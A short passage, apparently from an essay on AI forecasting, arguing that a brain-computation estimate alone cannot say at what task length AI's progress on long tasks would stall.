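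A critic can still use the brain to argue against extrapolating AI's steady progress on long tasks. If people plan over months using computation that no affordable machine can match, that progress should stall at some point. To turn this argument into a date, the critic would have to say at what task length progress stalls, which can't be derived from an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.
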